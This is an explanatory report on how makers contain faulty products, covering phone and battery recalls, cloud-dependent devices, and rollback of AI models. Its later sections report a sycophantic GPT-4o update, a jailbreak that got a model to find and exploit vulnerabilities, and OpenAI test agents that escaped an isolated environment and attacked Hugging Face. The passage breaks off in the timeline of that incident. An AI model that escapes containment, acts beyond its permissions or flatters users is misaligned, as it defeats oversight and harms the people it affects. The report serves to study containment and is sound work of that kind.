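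People who used their phones lightly could miss out on a free battery. Google suggested that owners who wanted one wait until the phone had reached 400 charge cycles, but it closed the offer on 8 July 2026. An affected phone that reaches 400 cycles after that date still loses capacity, but the programme no longer provides a new battery. Consumer law in some countries may still entitle the owner to one.

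### What a remote shutdown depends on

A maker can remotely switch off or limit a device only if the device is connected when the maker sends the command. According to Tesla's *Energy Support*, the company had remotely discharged nearly all the affected Powerwalls in the United States, and its technicians were discharging the rest. An offline battery stays charged until someone reconnects it or a technician arrives, so the recall notices asked owners to check that their batteries were online.

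The device also has to accept the command. Makers commonly sign their updates with a secret digital key, and the device checks the signature before installing anything. This works only while the device's software checks the signature and obeys the result. Consumer Action Taskforce's *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program*, a community wiki page, reports that independently made versions of Android have not adopted the battery limit. Google cannot impose it on a phone whose owner has installed one of them. Any scheme for remotely disabling AI chips or model weights would also need the device to accept the command.

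Companies between the maker and the device also have to cooperate. Samsung wrote the update that stopped Note 7 phones from charging, but Verizon decided when its customers got it. Verizon first refused to distribute the update, and its customers could keep charging their phones for 17 days after Samsung's start date, though this was still within the 30 days Samsung had allowed. If Verizon had kept refusing, Samsung would have had to find another way to reach those phones or rely on persuasion.

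Finally, the product has to be safe in its limited state. Emptying a Powerwall removes most of the stored energy that could feed a fire. Tesla told American owners that a discharged unit posed no operational risk, but its Australian notice, *Electrical safety recall* (2026), said that overheating could still lead to a fire, although Tesla had discharged most units and the risk was now very low.

A Pixel limited by the update still charges, so more of the danger may remain than if it were switched off. Android Authority's *A fifth Pixel 6a just caught fire* (2025) reported a Reddit user's claim that his phone had caught fire beside his bed after he installed the update. Nobody had verified the claim, and the article does not say whether the battery had reached 400 cycles. If it had not, the limits were not yet active. One fire would strengthen the case for replacing the batteries instead,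 but it would not show that the update failed to reduce the risk.

Some products cannot be switched off safely while people are using them. A maker that found a dangerous fault in a car's steering, for example, could not simply switch the car off on a motorway.

### Owners who paid for the full product

Many owners object that they bought a whole product and the maker then took part of it away without asking. One reply is that a battery fire can also hurt neighbours or fellow passengers, who never agreed to the risk. Another is that the maker can compensate the owner, though the compensation makers offered differed considerably.

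| Product | What the owner lost | What the maker offered |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Note 7 | All charging | A refund or an exchange |
| Powerwall 2 | Storage and backup power until replacement | A free replacement |
| Pixel 4a, affected phones | About 56% of charging capacity | A free battery, $50, or $100 towards another Pixel |
| Pixel 6a, affected phones | Some capacity and charging performance after 400 cycles | A free battery, $100, or $150 in store credit |

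9to5Google's *Google removes old Pixel 4a updates after battery patch* (2025) gave the amounts for the Pixel 4a, and TechRadar's *Got a Pixel 6a?* gave those for the 6a. Google inspected each phone before providing the free battery, and some Pixel 4a owners learned that they would have to pay for other repairs to get it. The battery was available only in certain countries. In Australia, Tesla said it would consider case by case whether to pay Powerwall owners for lost energy savings.

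Tesla also agreed in July 2021 to pay $1.5 million to settle claims that an update had temporarily reduced the range and charging speed of more than 1,700 Model S cars, according to Fortune (2023). Divided equally, that is less than $900 a car.

Norwegian courts awarded much more. Drive Tesla Canada's *Appeals court orders Tesla to pay compensation* reported that four Model S owners won 50,000 kroner each because a 2019 update had slowed their cars' charging. Tesla did not deny the slowdown but argued that it protected the batteries and improved safety. In April 2026, 32cars.ru (2026), a small Russian motoring site, reported that Norway's Supreme Court had rejected Tesla's appeal and that 115 owners would each receive the same sum, about €4,250. By its account, the court found that Tesla had made the cars worse with the update and had not compensated their owners.

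If that account is right, a safety reason did not excuse Tesla from paying. A maker could still limit a dangerous product under the ruling, but would bear more of the cost. That seems fair when the maker or its supplier was responsible for the defect. The ruling might also discourage a company from acting before it has good evidence of a danger.

### People who need the device in an emergency

Verizon's concern about phones also applies to home batteries. A discharged Powerwall cannot power a home during a blackout, and some households may rely on it to run medical equipment.

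For most homes a blackout is much more likely than a battery fire. Tesla's 22 reports amount to about one for every 480 recalled American units, and the five fires to one for every 2,100. But a fire can kill a sleeping family, while most blackouts are only inconvenient. Emptying the batteries therefore seems right for a typical household, but perhaps not for someone on a home ventilator who has no other source of power. A maker could lend such customers equipment or replace their units first.

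Advance notice also helps. The Pixel 6a reminder gives an owner 25 charge cycles to arrange a new battery, or nearly a month for someone who uses a full charge every day. Verizon's delay gave its customers time to buy another phone, but some of them spent the holidays with a phone that could catch fire.

### Owners who avoid the update

PhoneArena's *Unbelievable! Google denies Pixel 4a users the chance to escape disastrous update* reported that some Pixel 4a owners blocked the update or tried to go back to the previous version. Google made going back harder in January 2025 by removing every older official version from its website. The removal also affected people whose batteries were sound. PhoneArena warned that owners might instead download older versions from other sites, where someone could have tampered with the files.

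A maker can answer that containment can prevent most of the harm without reaching everyone. But many owners may still remain. The 4% of Note 7s not returned worldwide came to about 120,000 phones. The remaining owners may also be the least willing to cooperate.

An honest explanation could reduce the number of owners who refuse an update. An owner who read only Google's announcement about the Pixel 4a could reasonably see the update as a loss with no benefit, and might have decided differently after reading about fires. Owners who expect the next update to take something away also have a reason to disconnect their devices.

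### Ink cartridges and solar inverters

A maker that can disable a product for safety can usually do so for other reasons. HP used automatic updates to make its printers reject other companies' ink cartridges. It paid more than $1.3 million to settle one lawsuit over this, according to IT Brew (2024). Customers in a later suit claimed that HP had agreed not to restore the restriction but restored it in 2022 and 2023 through updates they could not decline.

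The courts have not stopped HP from issuing updates that block third-party cartridges. A settlement approved by a judge in March 2025 lets owners of certain LaserJet printers refuse these updates, TechSpot reported. HP admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing to customers in general, and the restriction stayed on most of its printers. In October 2025 a federal judge in Illinois found that customers who objected to an ink-blocking update had not stated a viable antitrust claim, but allowed them to try again, as Wood reported in *HP Ditches Antitrust Suit Over Third-Party Ink, For Now* (2025).

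Safety and commercial reasons can be hard to separate. In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in some American homes. Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the kind a house uses. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye denied controlling them remotely. It said that its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and that the check had failed without human involvement. Deye's contracts barred distributors from selling models in the United States that were not certified to American safety standards, and the company said that using them there could be dangerous.

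The households that lost power from their panels had not signed those contracts. Deye had deliberately built in the check, so this differs from a product failing because its maker's server has gone. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which suggests that the check depended on something outside the device. The blog's title includes the UK and Pakistan, but Deye said that only inverters in the United States were affected.

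Outside oversight can make such misuse less likely. Tesla carried out its Powerwall recall with the CPSC, which published the reason and monitors the results. Verizon's refusal also acted as a check, because it forced Samsung to account for people with no other phone. Carriers' independence can let them resist a bad shutdown, although it also lets them delay a necessary one.

Overseeing a manufacturer does little to stop an attacker who steals control of its devices. In *60 Hurts per Second*, the security firm Bitdefender described vulnerabilities in online platforms that manage solar equipment, run by Deye and another company, Solarman. Bitdefender estimated that the equipment accounted for 195 gigawatts, or about a fifth of the world's solar output. An attacker who gained control of such a platform might be able to switch off many separately owned devices at once, much as if a service they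 all depended on had stopped.

Makers can reduce this danger by building devices that accept only a narrow safety command, such as one that empties a battery but cannot overcharge it. The Pixel 6a limit has a narrow effect, since it applies only to certain phones and ends when the battery is replaced. But Google delivered it in a full Android update, and anyone who could send false updates through that channel could change far more than the battery.

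## Local software that stops when a central service stops

Samsung had to send an update to stop its phones from charging. Other products stop working without any command because they can no longer reach their vendor's server. Cloud-tethered software runs on the user's own machine but needs that server to start or work fully. It may depend on the server in up to four ways.

| What the copy needs | Example | What may happen when the server stops |
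|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | A program that checks its licence whenever it opens | The program won't open |
| Configuration | A work laptop that collects its employer's security rules | It uses old rules, or none |
| Data | A navigation app that downloads traffic reports | It sends drivers into traffic jams |
| Computation | A smart speaker that sends speech away for processing | It cannot answer |

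A program that can't get permission or configuration from the central service could usually still do its job, so its maker has to decide whether it carries on (fails open) or stops (fails closed). The maker has less choice when the service supplies data or computation, unless the device can use old data or do a simpler version of the work itself.

A program that fails closed stops working for its user because of someone else's outage. One that fails open keeps running without the check, which can harm whoever the check protects. That may be a vendor who loses a licence fee, an employer whose rules are no longer enforced, or the user, whose computer may open a malicious program. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to block the connection.

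### Apple's certificate server

On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released its Big Sur operating system, applications opened slowly or not at all on many Macs, including some still running older systems.

The trouble came from a security check. Developers sign their Mac applications with a certificate from Apple, which Apple can revoke if the developer distributes malware. When someone opens an application, a part of macOS called trustd checks with an Apple server whether the certificate is still valid. SentinelOne's *What Happened to My Mac?* describes this check as "fail-soft", meaning the application opens anyway if the Mac is offline or the service is unavailable.

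The macOS program trustd was meant to fail open, letting applications run when it could not reach Apple's server. But according to Daring Fireball's *macOS trustd bug* (2020), Apple had apparently not prepared for a server that a Mac could reach but that did not respond. Applications hung while trustd waited for an answer. AWS's support website had a similar gap in October 2025. It could work when another system was unavailable, but not when that system returned invalid responses. A program meant to fail open also needs a limit on how long it waits.

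Apple could end the problem for every Mac by restoring its servers. This took about an hour according to The Mac Observer's *Was Your Mac Slow on Thursday?* (2020), and "a few hours" according to AppleInsider's *Apple server issue caused app install, macOS update failures, runtime problems* (2020). Meanwhile, the developer Jeff Johnson found that applications opened normally if he blocked trustd's connection to Apple or took the Mac offline, according to AppleInsider's *Apple system issue causing app install runtime problems* (2020). Leaving the connection blocked also removed the protection against revoked software.

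Apple had introduced the checks without announcing them, probably in 2017, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?* (2021), and the outage brought them to public attention. Four days after the outage, Apple said it had stopped recording the internet addresses of Macs that made the checks. It also promised three changes over the following year, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020): encrypted checks, strong protections against server failure, and an opt-out setting for users.

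By August 2021 there seemed to have been no more outages, but Apple had announced nothing further about encryption, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021). Encrypting the checks is complicated because the usual method, TLS, relies on its own certificates, so a Mac might have to check one certificate before it could check another.

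Apple could have avoided the problem by switching the checks off. EFF, a digital rights group, explained that Apple kept them because they let it block a developer's software after discovering that it is malicious. According to SentinelOne, Apple hopes that revoking a certificate will stop the software from opening on nearly all Macs within minutes. The checks therefore made it possible for all those Macs to fail together, but they also let Apple stop a dangerous program on all of them from one place.

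### Beds that kept their last setting

Eight Sleep sells beds that adjust their temperature and angle. A machine-learning program in the cloud regulates the temperature, and in October 2025 owners also needed the cloud to control their beds from their phones. The AWS outage that month began at about 3 am in New York, when many owners were asleep.

404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reported that some beds had the heat on full and others were stuck in a sitting position. One woman unplugged hers. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*, the beds reportedly stayed at their previous settings. They kept running but their owners could not change the settings, so they neither failed open nor failed closed in the usual sense. Although keeping the last setting is sensible for a reading lamp, a heater under someone who is asleep would be safer if it returned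 to a mild temperature after a while.

Eight Sleep could not repair AWS, and it restored its features as AWS recovered. By the next day it was also releasing an "outage mode" that connects the phone to the bed over Bluetooth, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025). The mode lets owners turn the bed on or off, change its temperature and flatten the base during an outage.

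This suggests that the basic controls had never needed a distant server. Work on an offline mode may have started well before October, however, since one owner claimed that the company had told him about it after an outage in June. *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* suggests a commercial reason for requiring an internet connection. Customers rarely buy a second expensive bed, so Eight Sleep relies on subscriptions to Autopilot, its automatic temperature control, and it would be harder to justify making them mandatory if the bed worked well offline.

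### Porsches that locked themselves

Some Porsches have a factory-fitted Vehicle Tracking System, an anti-theft module with a satellite link. In late November 2025, hundreds of owners in Russia could not start their cars. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reported that other owners' engines shut down suddenly. Briefly's *Porsche panic in Russia as cars mysteriously bricked* says that Rolf, a large Russian dealership group, traced the problem to lost satellite connections. The modules responded to the loss as they would to a theft.

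An alarm has a good reason to fail closed. If it let the engine run without a signal, a thief could defeat it by jamming. Theft is a very unlikely explanation when hundreds of cars lose contact in the same few days, but each module can detect only the loss of its own signal. Cutting the fuel is also far more dangerous on the road than in a garage. A module that only blocked the next start would still stop most thieves, though not one already driving away.

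Each car had to be repaired separately. *Porsche cars in Russia turn into bricks after massive satellite security outage*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reported at the start of December that technicians knew of only one fix, taking the alarm unit apart and rebooting it by hand. The Moscow Times reported that some drivers had managed to disable or reboot the module. The loss of a shared link therefore created work that grew with the number of cars, just as CrowdStrike's update created work that grew with the number of computers it crashed. Porsche may also have had no way to send the cars a command while the link was down.

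A Rolf representative said someone might have caused the outage deliberately, but The Moscow Times noted that no evidence of this had emerged. According to ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025), early fixes included removing the device. This prevents the car from locking itself in another outage, but it also removes the car's protection against theft.

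### If the vendor closes the server for good

A vendor that goes bankrupt or no longer wants to pay for an old product may close its server permanently. How much of the product still works then depends on how its software handles the missing server. A program that fails open will still start. An Eight Sleep bed with the Bluetooth mode would keep its basic controls but lose automatic temperature control, which runs in the cloud. An undamaged product would be useless if it needed authorization from the server to start.

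Owners usually cannot repair software that stops when its central service does. The vendor can prepare for a shutdown by releasing a last update that removes the check with the server, or by publishing enough about the server for someone else to run a replacement. It has to do this while it still has engineers and the secret key that makes its devices accept an update, and it may have neither once it is bankrupt.

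Even a Bluetooth mode may eventually become unusable, because the owner still needs the vendor's app, and a phone bought five years later might not run it.

### A changelog that crashed a coding agent

An AI agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as editing files or running commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's computer, while the model that chooses the next step usually runs on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code can depend on a server for permission to sign in, an employer's settings, data files and the model's computation.

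On 7 January 2026, a changelog file crashed Claude Code. The program fetches this file, which lists what is new in each version, and reads the headings as version numbers. mldangelo's *Claude Code outage* traced the crash to the heading for version 2.1.0, to which a person or automated process at Anthropic had added the date. Claude Code could not interpret "2.1.0 (2026-01-07)" as a version number, so it failed to start. People who had not installed the new version had the same crash because their copies fetched the same file.

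Starting the new version once before its release might not have revealed the problem. One user in sneilan1's *Claude Code CLI was broken*, an online discussion of the crash, pointed out that the test would have downloaded the old changelog, which still worked.

Anthropic removed the date from the changelog in about two hours. mldangelo called this "a data fix, not a code fix", because the installed program still could not handle a badly formed heading. CrowdStrike's first correction in 2024 also removed the trigger but left the flaw in every sensor. Before Anthropic's fix, some Claude Code users replaced the changelog stored on their computers with an almost empty one, or edited the program's code. They could do so because the crash left the rest of the computer working.

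Other faults in the following months needed different repairs depending on which part of the agent failed. IsDown's *Claude Code Authentication Issues* (2026) records 32 minutes of sign-in trouble on 22 January. Six days later, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) listed Claude Code among the products affected by a problem with the model. These faults were on the server side, so users did not need to update the program. A memory leak, however, was in the installed program, and Anthropic's *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026) told users to update to version 2.1.29.

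An installed agent can sometimes return to an earlier version automatically. In April, version 2.1.120 crashed when people resumed an earlier session. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status notice, said the automatic updater would restore 2.1.119 on affected copies at its next check. In February, the Claude desktop application failed to start for some Windows and Mac users. Anthropic's *Claude Desktop failing to open for some users* (2026) told them to download a corrected version from its website, presumably because an application that cannot start may be unable to update itself.

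### When an employer's rules do not arrive

A company can set central rules for Claude Code, such as a ban on running certain commands. Each installed copy downloads these rules from Anthropic's servers when it starts and checks for changes every hour.

By default, Claude Code keeps running if it cannot fetch a company's rules from the central service. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that Claude Code then uses most of the rules it last stored. If a machine has never received any, Claude Code starts without them and displays a warning, but rules the company installed directly on the machine still apply. An administrator can choose a stricter mode, in which Claude Code exits if it cannot get fresh rules. Anthropic can also require the rules itself for some business accounts.

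Stored rules are a reasonable compromise, since most rules change slowly and a company misses only its latest changes during an outage. But the latest change may matter most if an administrator made it that morning to stop the agent from doing something dangerous. The stricter mode would enforce that change, but nobody in the company could start Claude Code while Anthropic's server was unreachable. Anthropic exempts the sign-in commands from this mode, so a user whose login has expired can still renew it.

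A company can also require a minimum version, which keeps outdated copies from starting. Anthropic's *Managed settings* notes that this does not end a session that is already running. A developer may leave such a session open for weeks.

### What remains after the model stops

Claude Code needs a response from the model before each new step, so Anthropic can halt the copies that use its servers by refusing their requests, without sending anything to users' computers. Tesla could discharge a home battery only if the battery was online to receive the command, but an agent that goes offline stops anyway because it can't reach its model.

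Stopping one model may not stop the software that uses it. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code sometimes retries a failed request once with a fallback model. Companies can also set it up to use a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, and the provider may then have to cooperate in the shutdown. A program that can switch to a model on the user's own computer would not depend on Anthropic's or the cloud provider's servers.

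Even if every request fails, the agent's earlier work remains.

| What the agent leaves | While the model is stopped | Who can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Files it changed | Stay changed, perhaps half finished | The user |
| Access keys it created or copied | Still work | The service that accepts them |
| Tasks scheduled in Claude Code | May come due but cannot get an answer | The user |
| A script scheduled in the operating system | Keeps running | Whoever manages the computer |

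Claude Code can undo its own edits, but Anthropic says this feature does not track files that the agent changes by running Bash commands. If the agent deleted a folder that way, the user would need a backup. Accidentally publishing an access key could do more harm than damaging files, because a stranger could keep using the key from any computer after the model had stopped.

Whether a scheduled task can start depends on where it runs. Anthropic's *Desktop scheduled tasks* explains that a local task starts only while the application is open and the computer is awake, whereas a cloud task runs even when the computer is off. Shutting a laptop would therefore stop local tasks but not cloud tasks. Anthropic's *Web scheduled tasks* adds that both kinds persist across restarts, so they could begin again once the model became available again. According to Anthropic's *Scheduled tasks*, Claude Code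 also restores unexpired tasks tied to a single session when the user resumes that session.

Some background agents also restarted after their users had stopped them. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.191* lists a fix that makes stopping an agent from the tasks panel permanent.

An ordinary script is harder for Anthropic to stop because it runs without the model. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes old log files every night, and a mistake makes it delete customer records as well. Anthropic could switch off all its models that afternoon, and the script would still run at midnight. Someone with access to the computer would have to find and remove it.

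## Containing and rolling back a model served by its developer

A developer can stop a model it serves through an API by refusing all requests, but a complete shutdown is rarely the best response to a fault. Every request and answer passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can instead change the model's instructions, block some of the traffic, or replace the model with an earlier one.

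### From a new prompt to a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out an early framework for using such measures, based on how security teams respond to break-ins. Under this framework, a developer should prepare for incidents, monitor how people use the model, act when something goes wrong, and afterwards restore service and learn from the incident. The paper describes 20 possible measures, from banning one user to destroying the model. The framework covers only models whose developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues considered these restrictions largely unenforceable for open-weight models.

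The main measures are listed here roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Measure | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Changes the instructions the model receives before every conversation | The tendency remains in the weights |
| Filter | Blocks certain requests or answers | It misses some harmful ones and stops some harmless ones |
| Limits on accounts or tools | Bans users, slows their requests, or stops the model from browsing or running code | The developer must know whom or what to limit |
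| Earlier model | Replaces the weights with a previous version | The older version may have faults too |
| Suspension | Stops serving the model | Every user loses it |

Developers usually suspend a model only after trying everything else, although suspension need not take long. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to hesitate because suspension can break customers' products and drive those customers to a competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had come to rely on either.

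Combining measures can make a correction less disruptive. In one of the framework's invented scenarios, a company limits how many requests customers can make per hour but exempts emergency services and energy companies it has already approved.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same institute, took up the framework and stressed that a developer also needs continuous logging and monitoring, and thresholds for when to act. Developers have since added some of these measures to their procedures, usually after an incident.

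### Five premises behind a rollback

The claim that a developer can roll back an API-served model combines five premises:

1. Someone notices the fault.
2. Engineers trace it to the model, and not to the servers or programs around it.
3. One party controls every running instance of the model.
4. A safe earlier version exists, and so does the capacity to run it.
5. The harm is reversible.

If each premise held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. Containment requires less, because a developer can suspend a service without knowing the cause of the fault or having an older version ready. It only has to notice the fault and control the running instances. Even a perfect rollback can't undo harm the fault has already caused.

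### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release of the GPT-4o update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had shown that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it started returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a message of 29 April in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback had finished for free users but not yet for paying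 ones.

Cloudflare had needed only six minutes to put an earlier settings file on its servers worldwide. OpenAI's rollback took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A large model takes time to load, and a server cannot use it to answer requests until it has loaded, so an operator would normally change servers in groups. If each group were a tenth of the total and took two and a half hours, the whole change would take 25 hours.

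Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

One likely cause was that OpenAI had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and people often like answers that agree with them. The A/B test also depended on what users liked, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault that came partly from training on those preferences.

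Once OpenAI had noticed the problem, the rollback was relatively simple. The update was the obvious suspect because it was only days old, and the previous version was still available. But that version was not entirely free of the problem, and OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. A rollback also could not reverse a decision someone had already made with the model's encouragement, such as quitting a job or ending a marriage.

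OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when other measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before everyone else.

### Three bugs that made Claude seem worse

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the decline to three bugs in the software and servers that ran the models.

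| What went wrong | When it began | Models affected | Correction on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back by 2 September |
| The most likely next word was sometimes missing | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back from 4 to 12 September |

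The misdirected requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even at 0.8%, someone who sends 44 requests has about a 30% chance of having at least one misdirected, if each is routed independently. In this case, later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had a run of bad answers.

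Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing at random among the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding another bug in the program that translates Anthropic's code for Google's TPU chips. This bug appeared only under certain conditions, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

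Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Its tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Many users had no trouble, which made the complaints look contradictory. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the increase to that day's traffic change.

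Anthropic had to correct its servers and the software on them, though a user who gets bad answers might reasonably conclude that the developer has changed the model. Returning to an older model might not have helped, since Haiku 3.5 had been released long before and also gave bad answers. Anthropic could undo two of the changes quickly once it had found them, but finding them took most of the time.

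### Copies of Claude on other companies' clouds

Anthropic also offered these models through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that give businesses access to AI models. The misdirected requests affected each service differently.

| Where customers used Sonnet 4 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Fix fully in place by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 16% in the worst hour | 16 September |
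| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at the peak | 18 September |
| Google's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% | 16 September |

The other two bugs did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Customers there used the same models but mostly avoided the faults, because these came from the way Anthropic ran the models on its own service. A company that used Claude through two of these services would have had some protection against such bugs.

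Having several hosts also slowed the repair. Anthropic began deploying its fix on 4 September, so the rollout to Bedrock took up to two weeks. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a public notice on 9 September in which Anthropic said that the problem had lasted from 5 August to 4 September and that it had rolled out a fix. By the later account, the rollout was still under way, even on Anthropic's own service. CrowdStrike had announced its fix similarly in 2024.

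O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to keep control over access, to take particular care when a partner holds a model's weights, and to make sure that companies supplying the computers adopt the same emergency procedures. Even when a contract obliges a host to withdraw a model, the developer may have to wait for the host to act, as Samsung waited for Verizon.

### Pinned versions and users who like the old model

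A business that builds a product on a model may not want the model to change without warning. Version pinning lets its program keep requesting one fixed version while the developer releases newer ones. The business avoids bad updates, much as some CrowdStrike customers avoided the 2024 crash by running an old sensor, but it also misses improvements. Unlike an old sensor, a pinned model runs on servers that the developer or its host controls, so if that version turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it without the customer's help.

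Pinning a model version normally keeps its weights from changing, but some of the software that runs them can still change. A customer who had pinned Haiku 3.5 in August 2025 could still have received answers with missing words.

Keeping old versions available also costs money. A developer that wanted an instant rollback for everyone would need roughly twice as many servers, half of them waiting with the old version. Serving the old version to a few pinned customers is much cheaper and shows that it still works, but in an emergency, engineers would have to load it onto many more machines. An old version may also become less safe over time, because people have had longer to find ways around its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing previous versions too when it is unclear whether rolling back would solve the problem.

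Some users will object to any change. The people in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o, and some may have been sorry to lose it. Neowin noted in its account of OpenAI's explanation that no single personality could suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million active users. If users object because of tone or familiarity, a developer can reasonably keep the old version as an option. The developer should be more reluctant to keep it if it harms the people who like it, for instance by encouraging bad decisions.

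O'Brien and colleagues expected withdrawals to become harder as more people came to depend on models. A developer that has promised to keep a version available for a year also has an incentive to doubt early reports that it is dangerous. A pinning agreement should therefore allow emergency withdrawal, and the framework recommends agreeing on this with customers in advance.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

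Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5 the same day, but only to a small group of trusted partners, because this version of the same underlying model had fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order came from the Department of Commerce, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

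The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time to tell whom the order covered, so it suspended both models for everyone, including customers who used them through partners such as Bedrock. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated a similar difficulty with banning users, who can be especially hard to identify when they reach a model through another company's product.

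The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that such a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading AI companies.

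Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension removed little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion. The government had not explained its concern in detail in its letter, so outsiders had little evidence from the government to compare with Anthropic's.

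One argument for suspending the model first is that the developer can restore service if the danger turns out to be small, but may be unable to undo a successful attack. But customers lose a tool they rely on, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*. A government that acts on weak evidence may also make companies less willing to share what they find.

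Returning to an earlier version would probably not have solved the problem, since Fable 5 was only three days old and presumably had the weakness from the start. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened. The new classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

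If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic said the few answers that got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker, but a developer also needs to notice repeated attempts and close the account.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 of them according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, but customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited longer.

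Anthropic then began working with these three companies and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also set out to create a team to watch for reports around the clock. The 2023 framework had recommended thresholds and monitoring of this sort. They could give companies and officials a shared basis for deciding when a suspension is necessary, though they would not prevent another government order.

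### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to an investigation by the research institute METR, described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), roughly 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

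The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. No customer depended on it, and OpenAI ran it on its own systems, so it should have been easier to contain than a public service. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows why containing it took so long.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
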